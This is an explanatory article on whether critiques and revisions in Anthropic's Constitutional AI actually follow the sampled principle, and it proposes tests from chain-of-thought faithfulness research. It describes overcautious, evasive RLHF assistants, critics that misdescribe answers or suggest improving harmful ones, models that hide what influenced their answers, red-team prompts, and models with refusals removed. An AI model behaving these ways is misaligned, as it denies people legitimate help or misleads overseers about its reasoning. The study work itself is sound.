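# Do Critique and Revision in Constitutional AI Apply the Cited Principle?

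## What happens in the critique-and-revision stage?

Constitutional AI (CAI) is a method for training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers. Developers write a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge harm in place of humans. Anthropic developed the method, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first described it in full in *Constitutional AI*. Training has a supervised stage, followed by a reinforcement learning stage in which the model is trained by reward. In the supervised stage, a model answers a provocative question, is shown one of the principles, criticises its answer, and rewrites it. A second model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers.

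In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic says its approach has "evolved significantly" since 2023. But outside researchers have copied the 2022 recipe, and its steps are simple enough to examine one at a time.

### Why replace human labels for harm?

Before CAI, Anthropic relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they chose. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two answers at every turn. On the helpfulness task, workers chose the better answer. On the harm task, they "red-teamed" the model, trying to provoke it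 into bad behaviour, and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers left the definition of harm to the workers' intuition.

The resulting assistants were evasive. Early in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising therapy whenever a user voiced displeasure. The researchers blamed the data, since "I can't answer that" is harmless and easy to learn. And because workers kept steering conversations towards the worse answer, the data had few examples of a good reply to a bad request, one that explains the problem and perhaps talks the person out of it.

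Bai and colleagues gave four motives for CAI. They wanted to get rid of evasive answers, find ways to supervise models that may come to match or exceed people at some tasks, and avoid collecting new labels every time the training objective changed. They also wanted transparency, because RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, which no one can read through and summarize, whereas anyone can read a page of principles.

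Anthropic added in *Claude's Constitution* (2023), a blog post for a general audience, that reviewing answers is expensive and may expose people to disturbing text. However, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 US crowdworkers for the harm task, warned them about sensitive content, and learned from surveys and informal feedback that they enjoyed the work. Low agreement is a greater concern for human labelling. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of the comparisons that both groups judged, compared with 50% by chance.

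CAI dispenses with human labels for harm only. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and people wrote the principles.

### The prompt and the draft

Each run of the supervised stage starts from a red-team prompt, a partial conversation that ends with a user's message. Bai and colleagues took 42,496 of these prompts from crowdworkers' attempts to "make the AI behave badly", in the words of the task instructions. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Anthropic then showed a language model a few existing prompts and had it generate 140,335 more, roughly three quarters of the total of 182,831.

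In the example Bai and colleagues use to explain the method, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The draft answer comes from a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained with human feedback on helpfulness but not on harm. The model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the researchers note that the advice is fabricated). A helpful-only model is suitable because its drafts usually contain something to criticise and it follows instructions well enough to carry out the next steps.

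### The principle

A principle in this stage is a pair of written instructions. The critique request asks the model to find some kind of fault in the draft, and the revision request asks it to rewrite the draft, usually naming the same fault again. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen such pairs and a program picks one at random. Two of them, shortened, look like this:

| Principle | Critique request | Revision request |
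|---|---|---|
| General harm | "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful, unethical, racist…" | "Please rewrite the assistant response to remove any and all harmful, unethical, racist… content" |
| Suitability for children | "Did the assistant's preceding response include anything that may be inappropriate for young children?" | "Please rewrite the assistant response to make it more age-appropriate for children" |

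The sixteen overlap a good deal. Roughly half ask about harm in general, with slightly different lists of examples (toxicity, racism, danger, illegality). The others are narrower:

- insensitive or socially inappropriate remarks
- suitability for young children
- legally questionable or dangerous advice
- offence against commonsense morality
- whether the user is baiting the assistant
- whether the answer sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist
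- misogyny and gender bias
- help with crime

The wording of the requests varies in ways that could matter. Some critique requests assume the answer has a fault, as the general one in the table does, while others ask whether it has one. Several ask for the strongest argument that the answer was harmful, which encourages the critic to overstate the case. The critique and revision requests in a pair also don't always match. In the pair about baiting, the critique request asks the critic to discuss the user's intentions, but the revision request asks only for an answer that says nothing harmful. Another pair lists sexism among the faults to look for but not among the faults to remove.

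Bai and colleagues describe their selection of principles as ad hoc and made for research purposes. According to a footnote in Anthropic's April 2023 policy memo, *Constitutional AI*, Claude had a different set of principles.

### The critique and the revision

In the wifi example, the pair of requests drawn is the one about general harm. A program adds the critique request to the end of the conversation, and the model continues the text with a critique saying that the draft is harmful because "hacking into someone else's wifi is an invasion of their privacy" and possibly illegal. The program then adds the revision request. In its new answer, the model tells the user that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, says "I strongly advise against it", and warns of legal trouble.

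Each step is added to the same text, so when the model writes the revision, its input contains the user's question, the draft, the critique request, the critique and the revision request. No separate mechanism checks that the critique is accurate or that the revision addresses it. Any influence the principle has comes from the model taking its wording into account as it generates text. The sampling is also random (Bai and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered), so the same draft and principle can produce a different critique on a second try.

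The helpful-only model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or a revision when asked for a critique. Bai and colleagues attributed this to confusion about the model's point of view. They addressed it with few-shot prompting, placing worked examples in the same format before the real case so that the model had a pattern to continue. They published five examples. Four concern harm, including a request for help with insurance arson, and the fifth concerns an overconfident answer about general relativity.

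The model reads these examples before it writes any critique. In two of the five, the critique approves of the draft and the revision repeats it word for word, which shows the model that it may leave a good answer unchanged. The four harm examples all use the same general critique request, which could lead the model to write about harm in general whichever principle is drawn. Two of the examples are also flawed. In the arson example, the critique says arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned". In the one about sexual consent, the critique calls for an added warning about minors, but the revision leaves it out.

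Later replications have also needed worked examples. In *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, applied Anthropic's pairs of critique and revision requests to the small model Mistral 7B. The revisions could begin with unwanted phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", so the team wrote its own worked examples to suppress them. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeats the stage with Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta. It describes sampling a rule for the critique and then sampling a rule for the revision. If those are separate draws, the critique could address one fault and the revision request another, which the pairing in the original method rules out.

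### Repetition and fine-tuning

The revised answer has the same form as the draft, so the model can critique and revise it again. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for each red-team prompt and drew a principle independently each time. If every pair is equally likely, a given pair, such as the one on children, would come up at least once for about 23% of prompts, and a third of prompts would get some pair more than once. After reading samples, the researchers judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later ones sometimes helped further, though less obviously.

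The last step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. The examples are prompts paired with revised answers, without the critiques. The model being fine-tuned is a fresh pre-trained one, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. To keep it useful, Bai and colleagues also included 135,296 ordinary requests written by people, each with two answers from the helpful-only model. They call the resulting model SL-CAI.

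Four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts make 731,324 revisions, or about 45,700 for each principle. Adding the 270,592 helpful answers gives about a million training examples, nearly three quarters of them revisions. These totals assume that training used all four revisions for each prompt. *Constitutional AI* mentions only the final revised answers in its overview of the method, but its detailed description specifies revisions from every round.

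### How researchers score the answers

Reading hundreds of thousands of revisions is impractical, so much of the evidence about this stage comes from a preference model, which is a language model fine-tuned on human comparisons of answers. It takes a conversation ending in an answer and returns a single score, and it is trained so that the answer people preferred tends to score higher. When the comparisons come from the red-team task, the result is a harmlessness score, and a lower score means a more harmful answer.

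A score on its own means little. The difference between two scores is what translates into a prediction about people. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and each round of revisions with preference models trained only on human feedback. They found that harmlessness scores rose with every round while helpfulness scores fell. The difference between two responses' scores gives the predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred, which is 50% for equal scores, about 73% for a one-point lead and about 88% for a two-point lead.

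They advised caution with these numbers because the scores predict human choices less reliably at the high end. In the human-feedback paper, Bai and colleagues thought that a dull refusal such as "I can't answer that" would probably be enough for a very good harmlessness score. A more important limit, for the question of whether the model applies its principles, is that the preference model never receives the principle. Its score estimates how crowdworkers would judge the answer overall. If the randomly drawn critique and revision instructions concern children, a revision that is inoffensive but still unsuitable for a child may therefore get a high harmlessness score.

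### What the later stage adds, and the two links

In the reinforcement-learning stage, SL-CAI writes pairs of answers to red-team prompts, and another language model picks the less harmful answer in each pair according to a principle drawn from a separate list of sixteen. Those choices and human choices about helpfulness are used to train a new preference model, whose scores serve as the reward for training SL-CAI further.

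The supervised stage, which comes first, depends on both the critique and the revision. The critique should address the fault named in the sampled principle and describe the draft correctly. The revision should then correct the faults identified in the critique. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. A model could write a fair critique about children and then produce a generic refusal, or it could fix a fault that was in the critique but not in the principle.

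In the wifi exchange, the critique names privacy and illegality and the revision deals with both, but this is weak evidence that either step applies the cited principle. The general-harm pair covers almost any fault a draft could have, so nearly any sensible critique would fit it. The revision request again lists illegality, and it appears in the same text as a question about hacking, so the model might have written much the same revision without a critique. Bai and colleagues also tried revising without critiques.

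## What would count as applying the principle, and how can it be tested?

To find out whether the principle had any influence, a researcher has to change the principle or the critique and check whether the text that follows changes to match. Agreement between the texts, as in the wifi exchange, isn't enough to show influence.

### The two links in symbols

Let $x$ be the prompt, $d$ the draft, $c$ the critique and $r$ the revision. Write the principle as $p = (p_c, p_r)$, with the critique request first and the revision request second. $M$ is the helpful-only model together with its worked examples, which stay the same throughout. Then

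$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x, d, p_c)$$

$$r \sim M(\cdot \mid x, d, p_c, c, p_r)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the program samples the text on the left from the model. Everything after the bar is in the model's context at that moment.

The first link, from principle to critique, holds if changing $p_c$ while $x$ and $d$ stay fixed changes the critique so that it assesses the draft for the new kind of fault and describes the draft correctly. The second link, from critique to revision, holds if changing $c$ while everything else stays fixed changes the revision so that it corrects whatever fault is described in the new critique. Both definitions require a matching change because a critique that varied haphazardly with the wording of the request would depend on the principle without applying it.

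The second formula conditions the revision on $p_c$ and $p_r$ as well as $c$, so the principle reaches the revision by two routes. On the critique route, $p_c$ shapes the critique, which then shapes the revision. On the direct route, the requests shape the revision because they are still in the context. With the pair on children, the instruction to make the answer "more age-appropriate" would probably be enough to guide the revision without any critique.

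*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the revision as a function of only the draft and the critique, which leaves out the direct route from the principle to the revision. By its criterion, the method succeeds only when the revision scores higher than the draft. A model could meet that criterion on every prompt without using the critiques.

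*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of synthetic reasoning problems, explains why matching texts are weak evidence. A chain of written steps can be consistent whether the model reasoned step by step or made up the explanation afterwards. A stronger test replaces a middle step with one that doesn't follow from the first, and requires the model's next step to follow from the replacement alone. Applied literally to CAI, this test would require the revision to depend on the critique and take nothing from the requests. CAI doesn't need to pass this test, since a revision that obeys $p_r$ directly still applies the principle. But the test matters if we want to read the critique as the reason for the revision.

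Drawing the principle at random helps test the first link, from principle to critique. The program picks the principle without regard to the prompt or the draft, so neither predicts which principle was drawn. If critiques written under the children pair discuss children more often than other critiques do, the critique request caused the difference. The critique itself, however, depends on the draft and the principle, which also shape the revision, so a match between critique and revision in ordinary CAI data is poor evidence for the second link, from critique to revision.

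### Five tests and their pitfalls

| Test | What the researcher changes | What a matching result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the principle | $p_c$, or both requests | The critique, or the revision, depends on the principle |
| Guess the principle | Nothing; a judge reads $c$ without $p_c$ | The critique carries information about the principle |
| Delete the critique | Removes $p_c$ and $c$ | Writing a critique adds something to the revision request |
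| Plant a false critique | Replaces $c$ with one that names a fault the draft lacks | The revision follows the content of the critique |
| Hide the principle | Removes $p_c$ and makes $p_r$ neutral when the model revises | The critique alone can carry the principle to the revision |

**Swapping** one principle for another is informative only when the two call for different critiques. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark for models that write out long reasoning, formalizes this condition. It plants flawed reasoning in a model's output and keeps the case only if the planted text supports a different answer from the one the model reached by itself. Otherwise, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the text or that it already agreed with it.

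Anthropic's sixteen pairs often fail that condition. Eight of them concern harm in general, so two different pairs drawn at random will both be general about 23% of the time. Swapping the general pair for the one about crime is also a poor test on the wifi draft, since a good critique would mention illegality under either. The misogyny pair is a better replacement because the draft contains no misogyny, so a critique that still discusses privacy has ignored the request. The misogyny request also calls for the strongest argument that something could be read as misogynistic, so a strained accusation would count as following it. Because the program samples at temperature 1, the researcher also needs several critiques per principle to check that they differ more between principles than within one.

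**Guessing** requires a judge, either a person or another model, to read the draft and the critique and pick the principle from the list. A random pick would be right 1 time in 16, or about 6%. Raw accuracy is misleading because of the near-duplicates. Suppose the researcher puts the eight general pairs in one group, the two pairs on illegal advice and crime in another, and each of the other six in its own, making eight groups. A judge who always recognised the right group but had to guess within it would name the exact pair only half the time, even if every critique followed its request.

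Scoring by group solves that problem, but a judge who always answered "general harm" would then be right half the time. Drawing equally often from each of the eight groups lowers chance accuracy to 1 in 8.

A judge can also identify the principle from a critique that merely repeats the request ("this may be inappropriate for young children") and contains no analysis of the draft, so the researcher needs to check the critique's accuracy separately. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses separate measurements. One judge rates the critique from the prompt, the draft and the critique, without seeing the revision. Other scores measure how well the revision carries out the critique and how much it improves on the draft. These measurements can diverge. In some cases, the same model followed feedback from a larger critic less faithfully than feedback from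 a smaller one.

**Deleting** the critique means sampling from $M(\cdot \mid x, d, p_r)$ and comparing the results with revisions made after a critique, as Bai and colleagues did in their ablation. Besides the criticism, deletion removes the critique request and leaves the model less text to work from. A placebo would help separate these effects. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) overwrites a model's internal activity at the positions of its written reasoning and, as a control, at an equal number of random positions elsewhere. For CAI, a simple equivalent would be a passage of the same length as the critique that contains no criticism.

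The most direct test of the second link is to plant a false critique, as *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) did with false corrections on graph-colouring puzzles. The false critique has to go where the model's own critique would be. When Han and colleagues planted reasoning in closed commercial models through extra conversation turns, the models often treated it as the user's words. If the revision acts on the false critique, it depends on the critique, though it is also a bad training example. A revision that ignores it is ambiguous, because the model may have recognised the mistake or may never have used the critique at all.

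Hiding the principle from the reviser removes the principle's direct influence on the revision. If the revision still reflects the principle, that must be because of the critique or because the model would have made the same changes anyway. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) includes a template that gives the reviser the critique, the user's request and the draft, but not the principle. A variation is to pair a critique request about children with a revision request about crime and see which fault the revision corrects.

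Tests that involve a revision also need a better measure of it than a general harmlessness score, which doesn't take the principle into account. *Seq@K* (2026) evaluates models over several rounds of feedback, and its annotators judged whether each new attempt satisfied none, some or all of the feedback. Many attempts that satisfied all of it still failed the task because the model broke something that had been fine while fixing something else. Researchers therefore have to score how well a revision follows the critique separately from its overall quality.

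### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has a model revise each draft in a set under four conditions. The model either sees a critique or doesn't, and the revision request either states the principle or just says "please rewrite the response". The researcher leaves the critique request out of the model's context in all four conditions, so the principle can enter only through the critique or the revision request. A judge who knows the principle scores how much each revision improves on the draft.

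| Mean gain over the draft (invented) | No critique | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral revision request | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Revision request states the principle | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The critique adds 1.1 points in the top row and 0.1 in the bottom row. An ordinary ablation compares only the two bottom cells, 1.8 and 1.9, so it misses that the critique can produce most of the improvement when the revision request doesn't state the principle. The critique and the statement of the principle in the revision request overlap in their effects, because if their contributions simply added up, the bottom right cell would be 2.9. A null result in an ablation can therefore mean that the critique is redundant rather than irrelevant.

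If the 1.5 were 0.5, the ordinary ablation would give the same result, but the critique would add only 0.1 in either row, and irrelevance would be the right conclusion. Only the top row distinguishes the two cases.

The original pattern might come from a ceiling on the judge's scale rather than from redundancy. If even an excellent revision rarely gains more than 2 points, a critique can hardly raise the score further once the request states the principle. Testing drafts with subtler faults would be one way to check.

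The test also needs enough drafts to detect small effects. If the difference between paired revisions had a standard deviation of 1 point across drafts, detecting an average effect of 0.1 points would take nearly 800 drafts (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level), while detecting an effect of 1.1 points would take about ten. A small ablation that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence even that the principle is redundant.

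### What research on written reasoning contributes

Much of this approach comes from research on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. A critique relates to the revision that follows it much as a chain of thought relates to an answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an assistant with 175 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from eight tasks in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the assistant continued from there before answering. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably settled on it without the reasoning. The reasoning changed the final answer more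 than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

They also found that reasoning can influence an answer without improving it. By both tests, the assistant relied on its reasoning more for logic questions from China's civil service exam than for any other task except algebra. Yet reasoning raised its accuracy on the logic questions by only about one percentage point, and it lowered accuracy on a text-completion task by nearly five points. A CAI ablation that compares average harmlessness scores could likewise miss the influence of critiques.

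On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, perhaps because the larger model could already answer confidently without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

Later work has made the requirements more explicit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation, and all of them carry over to critiques:

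- **Causal relevance:** altering a step alters the conclusion. If the critique could just as well have said the opposite, it fails this condition.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion rests on the stated steps. A revision that only obeyed the revision request would not rest on the critique.
- **Completeness:** the steps disclose every important cause of the conclusion.
- **Soundness:** the steps are correct reasoning. A critique that invents a fault is unsound even if the revision follows it.

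Models' explanations are often incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that put a ready-made answer in the prompt as a hint. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Still, a model could similarly rewrite an answer because the user's question is obviously about a crime, but give some other reason in its critique.

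How much the written steps matter seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and made it continue from there. The error carried through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school-level maths, where the model's accuracy without interference was 86.5%. The error rate was 22.3% on general knowledge (74.8% accuracy without interference) and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems (57.9%).

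The planted errors were numerical in the maths problems and verbal in the others, so Jia and Mu ran their own two-by-two comparison. Verbal errors on easy maths carried through only 6.5% of the time. Numerical errors on hard arithmetic carried through 64.5% of the time, so difficulty explained far more than the type of error did.

If the pattern holds for harm, critiques should matter least when the draft is blatantly harmful, as in the wifi example, and most when the fault is subtle or the model is weak. But most of the evidence comes from questions with right answers, and the *RFEval* results suggest that the type of task matters too. Han and colleagues judged 49.7% of outputs from twelve open models unfaithful. They found more failures in maths and code than in legal decisions and paper reviews, which are closer to what a critic does in CAI.

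Jia and Mu also note that when the answer is requested in a separate turn, the model can work it out again from the original question. The revision step in CAI has the same weakness, because the prompt and draft are still in the context and a model can ignore a planted critique and judge the draft afresh. Jia and Mu also found that explanations for ignoring an error are hard to classify. Among cases where the error did not carry through, the share that the judge counted as silently ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. Two human annotators, however, agreed in every case on whether the error had carried through. For a planted critique, the safest thing to count is whether the revision acts on the false fault.

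Editing the text of a reasoning step can overstate how much a model's answer depends on that step, because the model may just be responding to an inconsistency in the edited text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared two ways of altering a reasoning step in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on artificial lookup puzzles. Editing the text switched the answer to the predicted new one in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the model's internal activity at the same step, without changing the text, did so in 76.9%. The gap was widest, at about 20 percentage points, on the easiest puzzles. They recommend treating scores from text editing as upper bounds.

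*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that improvements on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others. For the training data in CAI, the second link requires only that the revision respond to the critique's text, and planting a false critique is a fair test of that. For the stronger claim that the model's own critique explains why it revised the answer, a positive result on this test is only an upper bound.

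## Do the critiques follow the principle?

Bai and colleagues include one complete run of critique and revision in an appendix to *Constitutional AI*. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the draft gives practical shoplifting tips, and four rounds of critique and revision follow. A helpful-only model with 52 billion parameters wrote everything after the question. The appendix includes the critiques but not the requests that prompted them, so readers must infer which of the sixteen pairs the program drew in each round. The run can therefore serve as a small, informal version of the guessing test.

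### Four critiques of an answer about shoplifting

In the first critique, the model writes that the draft gives practical advice on committing a crime and encourages the user to steal. It adds that the suggested targets, cheap items such as candy and gum, are popular with petty thieves, and that stealing them can harm low-income communities and store employees. At least six of the sixteen pairs could have prompted this critique. The pairs about crime and about illegal or dangerous advice are the obvious candidates, but four of the general pairs also list illegality among the harms to look for.

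The critique's main charge is accurate, but a smaller point is wrong. The model describes the draft as warning the user against getting caught, when the draft actually explains how to avoid getting caught. The remark about low-income communities is a stretch. In the revision, the model removes the tips, tells the user that stealing is unethical and illegal, and suggests assistance programs and food banks, which the critique hadn't mentioned.

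In the second critique, the model calls this new answer "perfect" because it identifies theft as unethical and illegal and offers alternatives. The critique gives almost no clue about which request the model received. Some of the sixteen requests ask whether the answer has a fault, and "no" is a proper reply to those. But the model could also have received a request that assumes there is a fault, and found none.

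The wording of the second critique in the theft run suggests that the model may have been following one of the worked examples it reads beforehand, whichever principle the program drew. In that example, a user wants to set fire to his boss's car, and the critique approves of the answer because the assistant recognised the plan as illegal and dangerous and suggested positive alternatives. The second critique has the same structure. The revision makes two small changes, replacing "against the law" with "illegal" and adding a phrase about the cost of groceries.

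The third critique therefore concerns almost the same text that the model has just called perfect. The model now writes that the assistant should point out that theft is illegal, mention its harm to society and discourage the user more strongly. The assistant already begins its two-sentence answer by telling the user that stealing is "unethical and illegal", so the first complaint is false.

The critique opens with the user's wish to commit a crime, which might point to the pair about baiting or to one of the general pairs that also cover harmful questions from the user. Its call for stronger discouragement would suit the crime pair. None fits well enough to show which pair was applied. The revision moves illegality to the front of the sentence, adds that theft would harm others and the user, and ends by asking the user not to commit a crime.

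The fourth critique clearly fits the pair on children. The model writes that "the frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children" and that the assistant should simply have stated that stealing is wrong. Neither the question nor the answer mentions children, and no other pair does, so the critique's mention of them almost certainly came from the request. The revision removes every reference to law and crime and ends with a line about acting ethically and respectfully.

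The fourth critique is the run's best evidence for the first link, from principle to critique, because it contains something that only one request could have supplied. But that link also requires an accurate description of the draft, and here the critique is weaker. It includes an objection to a discussion of legal consequences, though the answer had only called theft illegal and a crime. It also includes a recommendation to point the user to assistance programs, which the answer already did.

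The third critique calls for a statement about illegality, and the fourth calls for its removal. The program draws a new principle each round, so we should expect such reversals even if the model applies each principle faithfully. The reversal is therefore not evidence of a fault in the critic, but the third critique's mistake about what the answer contained is.

The example doesn't show how often any of this happens. Bai and colleagues chose it, and the question is so blatant that any critic should find something wrong with the draft. According to the appendix, it is one of a larger set of samples, which they put in an online repository.

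### What Anthropic's researchers concluded

Bai and colleagues read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model, including some they did not print, and wrote that the critiques "were sometimes reasonable, but often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". They repeat the point about inaccuracy when they introduce the shoplifting example. In both places they add that the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts.

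This judgement is informal, and the researchers don't report how many critiques they read, what they counted as inaccurate, or how often inaccuracies occurred. It is still informative because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own method. Also, 52 billion parameters was the largest model size they used, and their experiments suggest that larger models identify harm better, so smaller critics would probably do worse.

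The researchers complain about the critiques' accuracy, not their relevance. A critique can be inaccurate and still address the right kind of fault, as the one about children does. They never mention critiques that address the wrong kind of fault, but this is weak evidence that the critiques were on topic. Half of the requests are so general that most criticisms would look relevant, and the researchers don't say whether they compared the critiques with the requests that prompted them.

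Despite these problems, Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in the method they used for their main results, because critiques may make the model's reasoning more transparent and because this sort of reasoning may help a model uncover subtle harms. The first reason depends on the critiques being accurate. Someone who read only the third critique of the shoplifting answer would wrongly conclude that the assistant had failed to mention the law.

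### Requests that ask for a fault

Some of the overstatement may be a correct response to the instructions. The sixteen critique requests differ in how far they assume that the answer has something wrong with it:

| What the critique request asks for | Number of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The "strongest argument" against the answer, or for improving it | 4 | The strongest argument that the answer "might encourage crime" |
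| The ways in which the answer is, or may be, at fault | 5 | "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful…" |
| Anything harmful in the answer | 1 | "identify anything it said that was harmful, unethical, dangerous, or illegal" |
| Whether the answer has a fault | 6 | Whether the answer was "insensitive, sexist, racist, or socially inappropriate" |

Even a weak accusation has a strongest argument in its favor. Suppose the program draws the general version of this request when the answer under review is the one about food banks. A critic that follows the request might write that the answer presumes the user is poor. That objection is feeble, but it may well be the strongest one available, and the request doesn't require a good one. Relevance and accuracy, the two requirements of the first link, then conflict.

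Three of the four "strongest argument" requests concern harm, misogyny and crime. The fourth, in the pair about sounding like a sensitive friend or therapist, asks for the strongest argument for how the answer could improve. If the program is equally likely to draw each of the sixteen pairs, about 68% of four-round runs will include at least one of the four.

This wording makes sense in the first round. Most drafts probably contain a fault, and telling the critic to argue as hard as it can may bring out a harm that a more neutral question would miss. But three of every four critiques concern an answer that the model has already revised, usually removing most of the harm. The critic must then argue just as hard against answers that may have little wrong with them.

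The worked examples also influence the critic, and two of them counter the requests by approving of the answer. This may be why the model could call the shoplifting answer perfect in the second round. A single overstated critique can't show whether the request's wording was to blame, because the examples and chance also affect what the model writes. A comparison across many critiques could. If the wording is to blame, overstatement should be more common after "strongest argument" requests than after requests that ask whether there is a fault, while outright errors, such as the one in the third critique, should be no more common.

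Worked examples can also teach a critic to be inaccurate. Hugging Face wrote new ones for its replication with Mistral 7B, to show the model what good criticism looks like. In one of them, a user asks for ideas for pranks on a boss, and the draft answer suggests fake emails, fake documents and fake social media accounts. The critic's instructions are to point out harm in the user's questions as well as in the answer. The example critique faults the user for asking for ideas to create fake documents, meetings and social media accounts, but those were the assistant's suggestions.

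In a second example, from Hugging Face's experiment with a sarcastic chatbot, the critique is related to the principle but is largely aimed at the user instead of the answer. The request is to discuss whether the answer is insensitive, sexist, racist or socially inappropriate. The critique's first two sentences discuss the user's stereotypes about poor people. It then recommends care not to "inadvertently validate" them, without deciding whether the answer did.

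### Critics that overlook the harm

A critic can also fail by finding nothing wrong with a dangerous answer. Hugging Face noted that self-critique sometimes misses answers that conflict with the principles, but gave no figures. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, studied this kind of failure in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, to separate the effect of critique and revision from that of earlier safety training.

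They then gave each model 90 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots, with 15 from each of six categories of harm. Each model answered, criticised its answer and rewrote it once. One of the models, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model to imitate its larger model R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

All four models received the same critique prompt, with no list of principles and no random draw. The prompt instructed the model to identify whether the answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, to recommend a refusal if necessary, and to describe the changes that would make a problematic answer harmless. The experiment therefore tests whether a small model can find a fault in its own answer when the prompt names that kind of fault, but it can't show whether critiques change with the principle.

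The results differed sharply between models. The last two columns of the table show scores on tests the models took after Chacón Menke and Tan had removed the refusals. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and its column gives the unweighted average of the seven category scores they reported. The morality test asks yes-or-no questions about whether an action is acceptable, and guessing would score about 50%.

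| Model | Reduction in harm after critique and revision | Typical failure | SafetyBench average | Commonsense morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Strong, with no harmful answers left in several categories | Both of the failures below | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Strong | Noticed the harm but kept it and added warnings | 80.8% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2-9B | Limited | Did not notice the harm | 79.7% | 71.8% |
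| Qwen2.5-7B | Limited | Did not notice the harm | 79.1% | 53.7% |

Gemma and Qwen mostly failed at the critique step. Their critiques often didn't identify the harm in the answer, even though the request had named the harms to look for. Llama 3.1's critiques often identified the harm, but its revisions then kept the dangerous content and added warnings instead of refusing. The DeepSeek model failed in both ways.

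A worse problem was that some critiques recommended improvements to harmful answers, which could have made them more dangerous. Chacón Menke and Tan don't report how many did so. One likely reason is that the prompt asks the model to analyse an answer and describe changes, which it can do without noticing the harm. Anthropic's list has similar wording in two places. One general request asks for "specific details on how the assistant can improve its response", and the one about the sensitive friend or therapist asks how the answer could improve. If a critic misses the harm in a draft, these requests could lead it to make the harmful answer more useful.

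The paper reports harm rates only as a chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. It gives standard deviations of 31.60% for the DeepSeek model and 49.02% for Llama 3.1, and treats the lower one as a sign that the DeepSeek model reduced harm more consistently. A set of 90 yes-or-no scores would have exactly these standard deviations if 10 scores differed from the rest in the first case and 35 in the second. If the scores record whether the rewritten answer was still harmful, the DeepSeek model left about 10 harmful answers out of 90, and Llama 3.1 left either 35 or 55. On that reading, the standard deviations aren't evidence of consistency, because the standard deviation of yes-or-no scores depends only on how often the answer is yes.

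There are other reasons to be careful with the harm rates. The revision prompt tells the model to refuse if the question is harmful, whatever the critique concluded, and HarmBench questions are harmful by design, so a model could produce a safe rewrite after a useless critique. Chacón Menke and Tan also don't explain who or what judged the answers. Their account of the two failures is more useful for the first link because it concerns the critiques themselves, but it also lacks counts.

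### Recognising harm and criticising it

The SafetyBench scores suggest that Gemma and Qwen could recognise harm when given options to choose from. With their refusals removed, both scored nearly as well as Llama 3.1 and clearly better than the DeepSeek model, which scored lowest in six of the seven categories. Yet the DeepSeek model reduced harm in its own answers the most. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that the models can identify harm but vary in how well they apply that ability in an open-ended critique.

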